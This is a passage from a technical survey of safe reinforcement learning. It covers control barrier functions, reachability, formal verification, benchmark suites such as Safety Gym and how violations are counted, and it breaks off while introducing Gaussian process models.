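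*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the technical use of "safety" to Leslie Lamport, who introduced it for computer programs in 1977. A safety property means that bad things do not happen, and a *liveness* property means that good things eventually do. For the trolley, staying short of the 1-metre mark is a safety property, and coming to rest at 0.8 metres is a liveness property. Control theorists have studied liveness, in the form of stability, far more than safety.

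### Stability and the region of attraction

A target state $s^*$ is *stable* in Lyapunov's sense if the system stays near it whenever it starts near enough. For every distance $\varepsilon$ there has to be a distance $\delta$ such that

$$\|s(0)-s^*\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|s(t)-s^*\| < \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } t \ge 0$$

If the system also converges to the target, the target is *asymptotically stable*. If the motor responds continuously, the trolley's undamped policy ($k_2 = 0$) makes the target stable but not asymptotically stable, while the damped policy ($k_2 = 2$) makes it asymptotically stable.

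Nobody can check every trajectory one by one. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ makes that unnecessary. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory:

$$V(s^*) = 0, \qquad V(s) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \dot V(s) < 0 \;\text{ for } s \ne s^*$$

It behaves like the energy of a system with friction. For the trolley with $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 2$, let $e = x - 0.8$ be the distance from the target. The velocity then changes at the rate $-e-2v$, and one function that works is

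$$V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12 (e+v)^2, \qquad \dot V = -e^2 - ev - v^2$$

The derivative $\dot V$ is negative except when the trolley is at rest at the target, so the trolley settles there from any starting position and speed, as long as the motor can supply the required force.

This function certifies a policy that already exists. Ames and colleagues also describe a *control Lyapunov function*, which requires only that some available action make $V$ fall fast enough in each state:

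$$\min_a \dot V(s,a) \le -\gamma(V(s))$$

where $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$. Any policy that always picks such an action, and whose output changes smoothly enough with the state, stabilises the system.

Many systems return to the target only from nearby states. For example, a motor that balances a pole upright might supply only half the torque needed to hold it out horizontally. If the pole starts at rest more than 30 degrees from upright, it falls whatever the motor does. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which a given policy brings the system to the target. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, use the standard test for whether a set lies inside this region. If $\dot V < 0$ at every state other than the target in a level set $\{s : V(s) \le c\}$, the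 whole level set lies inside the region of attraction. The test uses a level set because a trajectory could leave an arbitrary region while $V$ was still falling, but can leave a level set only by raising $V$.

### Stable but unsafe, safe but unstable

With weaker damping, $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 0.5$, the trolley still settles at 0.8 metres, so the target is asymptotically stable, but it first overshoots to about 1.2 metres. If there is a wall at the mark, the trolley hits it before settling, so proving asymptotic stability is not enough to show that the trolley is safe.

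A policy can also be safe without being stable. If it always pushes backwards at full force, the trolley never passes the mark but accelerates backwards without limit. A more realistic policy could move the trolley back and forth between 0.2 and 0.6 metres forever, never converging to a single point, which might be exactly what a delivery task needs.

A Lyapunov function can still prove safety if one of its level sets fits inside the limit. For the $V$ above, the largest such set is $V \le 0.02$, which covers positions from about 0.66 to 0.94 metres for a trolley at rest. A trolley at rest at the zero mark has $V = 0.64$, so the proof does not cover it, even though this policy never overshoots from there. Ames and colleagues consider the approach too restrictive for another reason. A controller chosen to make $V$ fall also keeps the system inside every smaller level set it enters, so the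 system has to keep approaching the target even though safety only requires it to stay within the limit.

### The set of states from which the trolley can still stop

With at most 1 newton to slow 1 kilogram, the trolley brakes at no more than 1 m/s². From speed $v$, full braking takes $v$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, and the trolley covers $v^2/2$ metres. That is why it cannot be saved at 0.6 metres and 1 metre per second: it stops no earlier than $0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$ metres. At the same place and 0.8 metres per second it can stop at $0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92$. The condition for still being able to stop in time is therefore $x + v^2/2 \le 1$, or

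$$h(x,v) = 1 - x - \frac{v^2}{2} \ge 0 \qquad (v \ge 0)$$

For a trolley that is moving backwards, $h$ is just $1-x$.

The limit $x \le 1$ is a poor safe set because the trolley can be within it and still be certain to cross it later. An engineer needs an *invariant set*. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. A set is *forward invariant* if, under fixed dynamics such as the trolley with a particular policy, every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it for all time. It is *control invariant* if some policy keeps the system inside it. The set of states with $x \le 1$ is not control invariant, as the trolley at 1 metre per second shows, but the set with $h \ge 0$ is, because full braking keeps the trolley inside it.

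For the trolley a little school physics gives the set. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a general way to compute it. Let $\ell(s)$ be the margin to the danger, here $1-x$, and let $W(s)$ be the smallest future margin under the best possible control:

$$W(s) = \max_{a(\cdot)}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s(t))$$

Danger is avoidable exactly where $W(s) \ge 0$. With $f(s,a)$ for the rate at which the state changes, $W$ satisfies

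$$\min\Big\{\, \ell(s) - W(s),\;\; \max_a \nabla W(s)\cdot f(s,a) \,\Big\} = 0$$

The equation means that either the margin is at its smallest now, or the best action keeps $W$ constant. For a trolley moving forward, the best action is full braking and the margin is smallest when the trolley stops, so $W$ is again $1 - x - v^2/2$. If there are disturbances, the calculation also takes the minimum over them at every moment, as if an opponent were choosing them. The equation is then called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

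This equation takes a lot of computation to solve. The usual solvers work on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, the trolley needs 10,000 grid points and a machine with six state variables needs a trillion. An earlier method, which also uses a learned model, solves the equation to obtain a safe control law. Polymenakos lists avoiding this computation as one difference between that method and his.

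### The barrier condition

Once the function $h$ is available, how should an agent use it to choose actions? In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that, for a smooth $h$ whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the set $h \ge 0$ is invariant exactly when

$$\dot h(s) \ge 0 \quad\text{wherever } h(s) = 0$$

So $h$ must not be falling at the boundary. This is no guide to what the agent should do before it gets there. Some later researchers simply required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere in the set, and the trolley shows what is wrong with that. Its barrier changes at the rate

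$$\dot h = -v - v\,a = -v(1+a)$$

which is never positive while the trolley moves forward, and reaches zero only at $a = -1$. The trolley would have to brake at full force from the moment it started to roll.

A *control barrier function* in the current sense satisfies a looser condition:

$$\max_a \dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

where $\alpha$ is increasing and $\alpha(0) = 0$. The value of $h$ may fall, but only slowly when little of it is left. With $\alpha(h) = kh$, the trolley moving forward may use any force up to

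$$a \le \frac{k\,h}{v} - 1$$

With $k = 1$, at 0.2 metres and 0.5 metres per second, $h$ is 0.675 and the trolley may accelerate at up to 0.35 m/s². At 0.6 metres and 0.8 metres per second, $h$ is 0.08 and the trolley has to brake at 0.9 m/s² or more. With $k = 10$, it could coast in that state and brake harder later. Both values of $k$ keep the trolley short of the mark. A safety filter can use the inequality to decide whether to replace an action.

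Ames and colleagues prove that any policy obeying the condition keeps the set invariant, provided its output is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it cannot change arbitrarily fast as the state changes. Without this requirement, the inequality would permit a push into the wall when the trolley stands exactly at the mark with zero speed, because $\dot h$ is then zero whatever the motor does. A policy without jumps cannot make that push, because it has to brake fully in all the neighbouring boundary states where the trolley is still moving slowly forward. For closed and bounded sets the barrier condition is also necessary, since $h$ satisfies it on the set whenever some Lipschitz continuous policy keeps the set invariant.

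The theorem also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. The trolley's agent picks a force only every tenth of a second, so under the step-by-step equations the trolley needs $v^2/2 + 0.05v$ metres to stop. When it is at 0.65 metres and moving at 0.8 metres per second, $h$ is 0.03, which looks safe, but the trolley stops at 1.01 metres.

If noise pushes the system out of the set, a policy that also obeys the condition outside the set brings it back, according to Ames and colleagues. The trolley cannot always obey the condition there. At 0.95 metres and 0.5 metres per second, the condition with $k = 1$ requires braking at 1.15 m/s², more than the motor can deliver, so the trolley passes the mark before it returns. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which disturbances leave a somewhat larger set invariant. To allow for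 this larger set, the designer would in practice place the mark some way short of the wall.

### What robust and H-infinity control assume about the model

Every number so far depends on the trolley weighing 1 kilogram, and a heavier one needs more room to stop.

*Robust control* assumes that the model's form is right and that its unknown parameters lie within stated bounds. The engineer designs one controller that works for all parameter values within those bounds, the same idea as in a robust Markov decision process. For the earlier mass range of 1 to 1.25 kilograms, the barrier becomes $1 - x - 0.625v^2$.

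*H-infinity control* treats the model error as an unknown component in the feedback loop and assumes a limit on how strongly that component can amplify a signal, so the engineer does not have to say which parameter is wrong. If the rest of the loop amplifies signals by less than a factor $\gamma$, and the error by at most $1/\gamma$, the loop remains stable whatever form the error takes. Polymenakos describes the theory as a way to optimise performance while guaranteeing stability. A stable trolley can still hit the wall, so the engineer has to include the mark in the design separately. Both methods lose their guarantee if the real error is larger than the assumed bound.

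### Rules about the order of events

Some requirements cannot be expressed as a set of forbidden positions and speeds. Suppose a gate blocks the track at 0.5 metres, and a button at −0.2 metres opens it. The trolley must not enter the stretch beyond the gate, $A$, until it has pressed the button, $B$. Moving to 0.6 metres is therefore safe only if the trolley has already pressed the button; otherwise it hits the gate.

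*Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules. It combines statements about the present with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and the gate rule reads

$$\neg A \;\,\mathsf{U}\;\, B$$

In its standard form, the "until" operator also requires that $B$ happen at some point, so a trolley that never leaves the zero mark breaks the rule. The weaker form does not require $B$ to happen, which makes the rule a pure safety property in Lamport's sense.

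To check the rule, a program first translates it into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that tracks the events in a run that are relevant to the rule. This automaton needs three states. It starts in "waiting" and moves to "done" if the trolley presses the button, or to "broken" if the trolley enters $A$ first. After either move, it remains in that state.

The next step is to form the *product* of the automaton and the decision process. Each state of the product pairs the trolley's state with the automaton's state, and the two update together. If the trolley's positions and speeds form a grid of 1,000 states, the product with the three-state automaton has 3,000. This turns a rule about history into a rule about single states: avoid every pair that contains "broken". Tracking the remaining cost budget, as in state augmentation, works the same way.

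*Probabilistic model checking* then calculates how likely a violation is. If $T$ is the set of bad states, the highest probability of ever reaching it is the smallest solution of

$$p(s) = 1 \;\text{ for } s \in T, \qquad p(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,p(s') \;\text{ otherwise}$$

The maximum is an upper bound on the risk of every possible policy, and the minimum is the smallest risk that any policy can achieve. PRISM is a widely used tool for calculating both. Simulation needs millions of runs to detect an event with a probability of one in a million. The calculation avoids this, but it requires the transition probabilities, and the number of states grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed.

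Hasanbeig, Abate and colleagues use the automaton to train an agent instead. Polymenakos explains that they translate a rule into a type of Büchi automaton, which handles endless runs by checking whether certain states recur forever. It can therefore represent rules such as "keep returning to the charger". They derive a reward function from the product of this automaton and the task's decision process, so nobody has to invent a penalty and tune its weight. Polymenakos writes that this reward ensures safety by design, but that can only be true of the final policy, and only if the rule is achievable. A model-free agent can still break the rule during learning, as it can with a penalty.

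### Letting the agent explore only what a proof allows

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) protect the learning phase in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*. Their running example is a robot that crosses a grid while a janitor wanders at random. They take the product of a decision process, which describes the robot's possible moves, and an environment model, which describes the janitor's random ones. The transition probabilities are known, but the robot learns the fuel cost of each surface only by driving there.

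In this literature, a *scheduler* is a policy. A *permissive scheduler* allows several actions in each state, and it is safe if every policy that chooses only allowed actions keeps the probability of disaster below a limit $\lambda$. Q-learning can then explore the allowed actions freely.

Finding such a set is harder than it sounds. In a small example from the paper, the agent chooses between $a$ and $b$ in one state and between $c$ and $d$ in another, and the limit is 0.3. Only the combination of $a$ with $c$ is unsafe, with a probability of 0.36. Each of the four actions therefore belongs to some safe policy, but leaving all four open would let the agent combine $a$ with $c$. One of the two has to go, and a perfectly safe policy goes with it. The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states, so Junges and colleagues do not try to describe all safe policies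 at once. They give a solver a true-or-false variable $y_{s,a}$ for each action and a bound $p_s$ on the risk from each state, with these conditions:

$$p_{\text{start}} \le \lambda, \qquad p_s = 1 \;\text{ for } s \in T, \qquad y_{s,a} \Rightarrow p_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,p_{s'}$$

A permissive scheduler must allow at least one action in every state. The solver returns one such scheduler, and the robot learns the lowest-cost policy within it. The algorithm then excludes that policy and uses the solver to find another scheduler. It stops when the best cost so far meets the target or equals a lower bound, which it computes by ignoring safety and assuming the lowest possible cost for everything the robot has not tried.

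On a janitor grid with 625 states and $\lambda = 0.1$, the first permissive scheduler already contained the best safe policy, with a fuel cost of 88.6, but the algorithm could not confirm this because its lower bound stayed at 84. A second problem, in which an explorer has to keep in radio contact, was harder. With 1,495 states, the best cost after seven rounds was 78.2, against a true optimum of 72.9. The lower bound was 0.42, too low to be useful, because a robot that never uses its radio spends almost no energy. Solvers asked for highly permissive schedulers often confined the robot to a small part of the state space. Actions allowed in unreachable states also added to the count of permitted actions, and allowing them did not reduce safety.

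The guarantee covers every action the robot tries while learning, whereas a penalty or an automaton-based reward gives no such guarantee. But it only limits the probability of a collision, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the robot may still hit the janitor in one run out of ten, both during and after training.

Mason (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, reduces the size problem by verifying a much coarser model. An engineer and an expert in the application describe only the parts of the task that matter for safety. A model checker finds high-level policies that meet the requirements, the user picks one, and the chosen policy becomes a set of rules restricting what the learner may do in the detailed task. The test cases include an agent that collects flags in an area with security cameras and an assistant that guides a person with dementia through washing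 their hands. If the learned policy is unsafe, the abstract model must have been wrong, so the method corrects the model from the data and starts again. This repair procedure is sensible, but the agent can behave unsafely before the mistake in the model is found.

### How these notions differ from those of reinforcement learning

| Notion | Requirement | Applies to | Model in the standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
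| Region of attraction | The system converges to the target | Every state in the region | Known dynamics |
| Control invariant set, barrier function | Some action always keeps the system inside | Every state in the set | Known dynamics |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Control avoids danger under the worst disturbance | Every state with $W \ge 0$ | Known dynamics, bounded disturbance |
| Probabilistic model checking | The chance of breaking the rule is at most $\lambda$ | Runs from the starting state | Known transition probabilities |
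| CMDP | Expected total cost is within the budget | The average over runs | None required; the agent can learn from experience |

A CMDP allows occasional episodes in which the trolley reaches 0.6 metres at 1 metre per second. In every episode, the barrier condition rules out the push that would take the trolley there. It does so before any cost appears, while the trolley is still far from the mark and an agent without a model would have no sign of danger.

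This strict guarantee requires bounded disturbances. Gaussian disturbances are unbounded, so instead of guaranteeing that the system never leaves the set, a controller has to keep the probability of leaving it within a given number of steps below a stated limit. The invariant-set requirement then becomes much the same as a joint chance constraint in reinforcement learning.

The bigger difference is that Junges and colleagues take the dynamics as given and learn the costs, whereas an engineer putting a model-based agent on a new machine can usually write down what is dangerous but not how the machine will respond. The control conditions carry over to a learned model if they hold for every dynamics function within its error bands. For stability, Berkenkamp and colleagues require $\dot V$ to be negative even at the upper end of the model's error band, with a further margin for the gaps between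 the states they check. Lyapunov-based learning builds on this test, which ensures with at least a chosen probability that the level set lies in the true region of attraction, provided that the unknown part of the dynamics is as smooth as they assume.

Polymenakos describes two methods for checking logical rules with learned models. One draws trajectories from a Gaussian process model and counts how many obey the rule. The other calculates the probability that the rule is obeyed for each possible setting of the model's parameters, then averages over the settings that the data support. This average mixes randomness between runs with uncertainty about the model, so 90% could mean that the machine breaks the rule in one run out of ten, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that it always breaks the rule.

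### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this approach to advanced AI in general. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both and supplies a proof that others can audit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone must still show that the world model matches the world, and adds that even small language models are far too large for current verification tools. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that proofs about simplified models will give strong guarantees against major threats soon. A reply from within the project, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that the model need not be exact as long as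 its bounds contain the truth. The range for the trolley's mass works this way, but a trolley is easy to weigh, and nobody has a comparable procedure for a whole society. Dalrymple also launched a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British public research funder. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says he cancelled a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, redirects the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof, and judges timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely than before. The programme, due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page confirms that it dropped a planned funding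 call for applications that control physical systems.

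## How safety is tested and counted

Most learned policies have no proof of safety, so researchers judge them by running them and counting failures. They do this mostly in simulation, on a few shared suites of tasks. Even on the same suite, a method can look safe or dangerous depending on how failures are counted.

### The test suites

Ray, Achiam and Amodei presented OpenAI's *Safety Gym* suite in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. A simulated robot on a cluttered floor has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. It should stay out of hazard zones and avoid fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each step with an unsafe interaction counts as 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Users can set their own limit on the total,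 but Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their experiments, or 2.5% of the steps, and other researchers have kept using it.

The robot senses hazards through a simulated lidar with a separate channel for each kind of object, so it doesn't have to work out whether something is a vase or a pillar. The layout changes every episode, so memorising a route doesn't help. The easier goal tasks include one vase, but hitting it doesn't count as a safety violation.

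In *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite after the software connecting it to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates. They kept the main tasks and the budget of 25. The new tasks include legged robots that get more reward for running faster but have to respect a speed limit, and a pair of robotic hands that have to throw and catch a ball without bending a finger too far. In some tasks the agent gets camera images, so it has to learn what a hazard looks like.

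The Real-World RL suite (RWRL) takes familiar simulated tasks and adds problems found in real machines, such as delays, noise and stuck sensors. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, use it to swing up a pole on a cart and to make three simulated bodies walk. The constraints are yes-or-no checks at each step. In the cart task, they limit the cart's position and acceleration, and the pole's speed when it is nearly upright. The user can show these checks to the agent or just record them, and one setting makes them all stricter or looser. In the paper's main constraint experiment, the learner ignores the constraints, so the experiment counts violations but sets no limit on them.

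Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to compare reinforcement learning with conventional control. Controllers balance a pole on a cart or fly a quadrotor, within limits that apply at every step. They have access to the limits and an approximate model of the physics as formulas, which a barrier function needs. In one test, the quadrotor has to follow a path that deliberately goes outside its limits, so it must give up either accuracy or safety.

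| Suite | Typical task | What counts as unsafe | Usual budget | What the agent can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Reach goals, press buttons, push a box | Entering hazard zones, touching the wrong objects | 25 per 1,000 steps | Hazards, by lidar |
| Safety-Gymnasium | The same, plus running and circling | The same, plus speeding and crossing boundaries | 25 per episode | Hazards, by lidar or camera |
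| RWRL | Swing up a pole, walk | Exceeding limits on position, speed, angle or force | Set by the user | The checks, if the user shows them |
| safe-control-gym | Balance a pole, fly a quadrotor | Exceeding a limit on state or input | None: limits hold at every step | The limits, as formulas |

The meaning of a good score depends on what the agent can see. A trolley that is given the mark's position only has to learn how it brakes. If it has to find the mark through a camera, it can also fail by not recognising it. A clean record on safe-control-gym is therefore evidence that a method controls well, but not much evidence that it would notice a hazard.

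### Four ways to count

Suppose a learner trains for $K$ episodes, with cost $C_k$ in episode $k$ and a budget $d$. Researchers can report the *final cost*, which is the average cost of the finished policy in separate test episodes, or they can look at the training record:

$$\text{total} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k, \qquad \text{largest} = \max_k C_k, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\text{number of episodes with } C_k > d}{K}$$

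A stricter version of the share counts every episode with any cost. With a budget of 25, an episode with 20 unsafe steps is a violation only under the stricter version, so a robot can hit something in every episode and still have no violations under the first version.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final return, the final cost and the *cost rate*, the total training cost divided by the number of steps. They prefer the rate to the total because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They admit that averaging over a very long run can hide a bad start, and that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. A low rate can also hide a large number of unsafe steps. Their simpler robots train for 10 million steps, so a run that stays exactly on budget throughout contains 250,000 unsafe steps.

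How safe a learner looks can depend heavily on the measure, as three hypothetical learners show. Each trains for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The first has a cost of 200 in each of its first 100 episodes and 5 in each episode after that. The second has a cost of 20 in every episode. The third has a cost of 600 in ten episodes scattered at random through training and zero in the rest, and its final policy still has a cost of 600 in one episode out of a hundred.

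| Measure | Bad start | Steady | Rare disasters | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected final cost | 5 | 20 | 6 | Bad start |
| Total training cost | 24,500 | 20,000 | 6,000 | Rare disasters |
| Largest cost in an episode | 200 | 20 | 600 | Steady |
| Episodes over budget | 10% | 0% | 1% | Steady |
| Episodes with any cost | 100% | 100% | 1% | Rare disasters |

All three learners also pass the cost-rate test, since even the first averages 24.5 per episode. If training happens in a simulator, the first learner's early crashes harm nobody, so the final cost is the sensible measure. If the cost is wear on a gearbox, the total matters more. If a single bad episode would destroy the robot, the third learner is the worst choice, even though it has the lowest total.

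A test also has to match the guarantee a method offers. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* both require the expected cost to stay within budget in every training episode. Neither the final cost nor the average over training can test this. The largest episode cost comes closest, but it is imperfect because the policy may change after each episode, so each version may run only once. The cost of that one episode can be over budget when the policy's expected cost is not, or the reverse.

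Discounting causes another mismatch. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) defines its constraint on discounted cost, as is common, but reports undiscounted cost in its tests. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and unsafe steps spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, a discounted cost of 25 corresponds to about 250 unsafe steps. Unless someone rescales the budget, a method could meet a limit of 25 on discounted cost and still exceed the same limit on undiscounted cost tenfold.

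Averaging over tasks can also hide failures. Ji and colleagues use a summary score that divides the average normalised reward over ten tasks by the average normalised cost. In one row of results, an algorithm exceeded its budget by between 10% and 75% on all four navigation tasks, but its average cost was only 0.90 of the budget because it stayed under budget on the six running and swimming tasks. Ray and colleagues avoid this by averaging only the excess over budget, so a low cost on one task can't offset an excess on another.

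### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy violates its limit with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. With 95% confidence, the violation rate is at most 26% after ten clean episodes and 5.8% after 50. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean episodes. At ten seconds per episode, the trolley would have to run continuously for almost a year. A single violation would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million episodes.

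The rule uses only the count, so it doesn't take into account how far short of the mark the trolley stopped. Fifty stops at least 20 centimetres short are more reassuring than 50 stops with a centimetre to spare, but turning these margins into a probability requires an assumption about how often much worse stops occur. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test, so 50 clean runs on a dry track are no evidence about a wet one.

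### Why a thousand episodes may count as one

Episodes from one training run are not independent evidence about the method, because they share a random starting point, called a *seed*, and each policy depends on the data from earlier episodes. Early luck can affect the rest of the run. Suppose half of all runs produce a policy that never crashes, and the other half produce one that crashes in every tenth episode. Someone who trains once and gets a policy that never crashes can test it a thousand times without learning that the method fails in half of all runs.

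Researchers have to repeat the training to learn about the method. Ray and colleagues used three seeds, Ji and colleagues describe ten evaluation runs using "over 3 seeds", and Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds with 128 test episodes. If all three training runs are safe, the same formula puts the upper limit on the share of unsafe runs at 63%. With ten safe runs, the limit is 26%.

The extra test episodes do help to estimate average cost, but less than their number suggests. With $m$ episodes from each of $k$ runs, and a correlation $\rho$ between costs in the same run, the equivalent number of independent episodes is

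$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For ten runs of 128 episodes and a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,280 episodes are worth about 93.

Hardware experiments are smaller still, because each repetition takes a person's time and wears out the machine. Zheng and colleagues repeated the training three times on their soft robotic arm. Three runs without a failure on a real robot are good evidence that a method can work there, but they provide very little information about how often it fails.

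Measured safety can also vary with how an algorithm is implemented. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of the same algorithm on a running humanoid. Two earned almost the same reward, but one had a cost of 2.38 times the budget and the other 0.79 times. Chance may explain part of the gap, but a safety result attributed to an algorithm may still be due to its implementation.

Published counts also usually leave out some violations. Researchers train an agent many times to find good settings, and the crashes in those trial runs rarely appear in the results. These crashes are harmless in a simulator but would be real on a physical machine. Some counts also exclude violations during a warm-up period at the start of training.

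### Recent criticism

The budget of 25 has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) accept a positive budget for things like battery use or wear, but argue that it makes no sense when any violation would be catastrophic, so they set the budget to zero. They also object that a positive budget confuses the definition of the problem with a setting tuned to make training work.

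*Safety-Gymnasium* experiments from the following year give that second objection some support. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), researchers typically choose a budget for each task so that the limit is neither too loose nor too tight. The paper reports that with a uniform budget of 20, returns on the push and button tasks fell to near zero for every method, which made the methods impossible to tell apart. Choosing a budget for each task is a reasonable way to compare algorithms but an odd way to decide how many collisions are acceptable, because the limit gets looser as the task gets harder. The collapse is less clear on the push task than on the button task. Returns on the push task were between 0.7 and 1.9, while agents that ignored cost altogether earned at most 1.4 on the push tasks in Ji and colleagues' tables, though the set-ups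 may differ.

The zero violation rate that Wagner and colleagues propose applies only to the finished policy, because they assume that training takes place where crashes do no harm. Even for that policy, no number of test episodes without a violation can confirm a rate of exactly zero.

Tomilin and colleagues criticise the suites for being too slow, which discourages researchers from repeating their experiments. Their replacement, CRAX, runs the simulation on graphics processors and trains up to 200 times faster than comparable older suites. As they added seeds, the uncertainty in their results fell quickly up to five and slowly after that, and they settled on ten. Five seeds may be enough to estimate an average, but they have a 59% chance of missing a failure that affects one training run in ten.

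CRAX keeps the cost budget of 25 and still counts a policy as safe if its average cost is below that. The extra speed could instead be used to test for rare failures. At 1,000 steps per episode, three million test episodes would take three billion steps, six times as many as one CRAX training run. That would make it possible to test for a simulated violation rate of one in a million, although the simulator would have to be accurate about events that rare.

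## Learning a model of the system that states its own uncertainty

To judge a policy without running it, the agent needs an error band around its model's predictions that is right even in states it has not visited. Researchers who want to prove something about the band usually use *Gaussian process* (GP) regression, which gives a mean and a variance for every prediction. Larger problems need neural networks, which have much weaker guarantees.

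### Gaussian process regression

Each transition of the trolley gives an input $z = (x, v, a)$ and an output, say the change in velocity over the next tenth of a second. A GP starts from an assumption about how outputs at different inputs are related. The *kernel* gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, and a common choice is the squared exponential:

$$k(z,z') = s^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

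The signal variance $s^2$ sets how far the function typically strays from its average. The *length scale* $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs have little to do with each other. Under this assumption the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Conditioning on $n$ measured outputs $y$ gives another normal distribution, with mean and variance

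$$\mu_n(z) = \mathbf k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf k_n(z)$$

Here $K_n$ holds the covariances among the data points, $\mathbf k_n(z)$ holds those between $z$ and the data, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the jolts. The mean is a weighted sum of past outputs. The variance is its value without data minus the amount that the data explain. This variance covers only epistemic uncertainty, so $\sigma^2$ must be added when predicting the next measured state. If the state has several coordinates, the agent fits one GP to each.

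The formula for the variance does not include the outputs $y$, so the width of the band depends on where the agent has been, not on what it measured there. As long as the settings stay fixed, a surprising measurement shifts the mean but does not widen the band.

The agent usually fits $\ell$, $s$ and $\sigma$ by maximising the probability of the data:

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top (K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac12 \log\det(K_n+\sigma^2 I) \;-\; \tfrac n2 \log 2\pi$$

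The first term favours settings that fit the data well, and the second penalises settings flexible enough to fit almost any data. Outputs that vary quickly between neighbouring inputs lead to a short length scale, while scatter in the results of repeated pushes leads to a larger $\sigma$.

It is better to predict the change of state than the next state because, far from the data, a GP's mean returns to its starting value, normally zero. A GP for the next state would then predict that the trolley jumps to the zero mark and stops, while a GP for the change predicts that it keeps its position and velocity, which is nearly right over a tenth of a second. An engineer with a rough simulator can use it as the starting mean and leave the GP to learn only the simulator's error.

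### One data point and two length scales

Suppose the agent has one noise-free measurement and $s = 1$. At distance $d$ from it, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma(d) = \sqrt{1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}$$

At distance 1, the predictive standard deviation is 0.80 with a length scale of 1 and 0.47 with a length scale of 2. The data are the same, so the narrower band comes entirely from assuming a smoother function. If that assumption is wrong, the band looks the same as one narrowed by data.

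Fitting cannot choose between the two settings here, because with one data point $K_n$ is 1 whatever the length scale, so both make the measurement equally probable. More data would distinguish them, but only for the region where the agent collected it. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, expect functions to be least smooth in unsafe areas. In their example, a system multiplies its distance from the target by a constant at every step. It converges if the constant is 0.9999 and diverges if it is 1.0001. Fitting to data from the safe side would give a much smoother function.

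### From an error band to a guarantee

If the true function were a random draw from the GP, two standard deviations would cover it at any single input about 95% of the time. A safety proof needs a band that covers one fixed function at every input at once, after every episode. A model is *calibrated* in this sense if

$$P\big(|f(z)-\mu_n(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(z)\ \text{ for all } z \text{ and } n\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

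The size of the factor $\beta_n$ depends on how large and how rough the true function can be. Every kernel defines a space of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), made of weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps and their limits. For $f = \sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot,z_i)$, the norm in this space is given by

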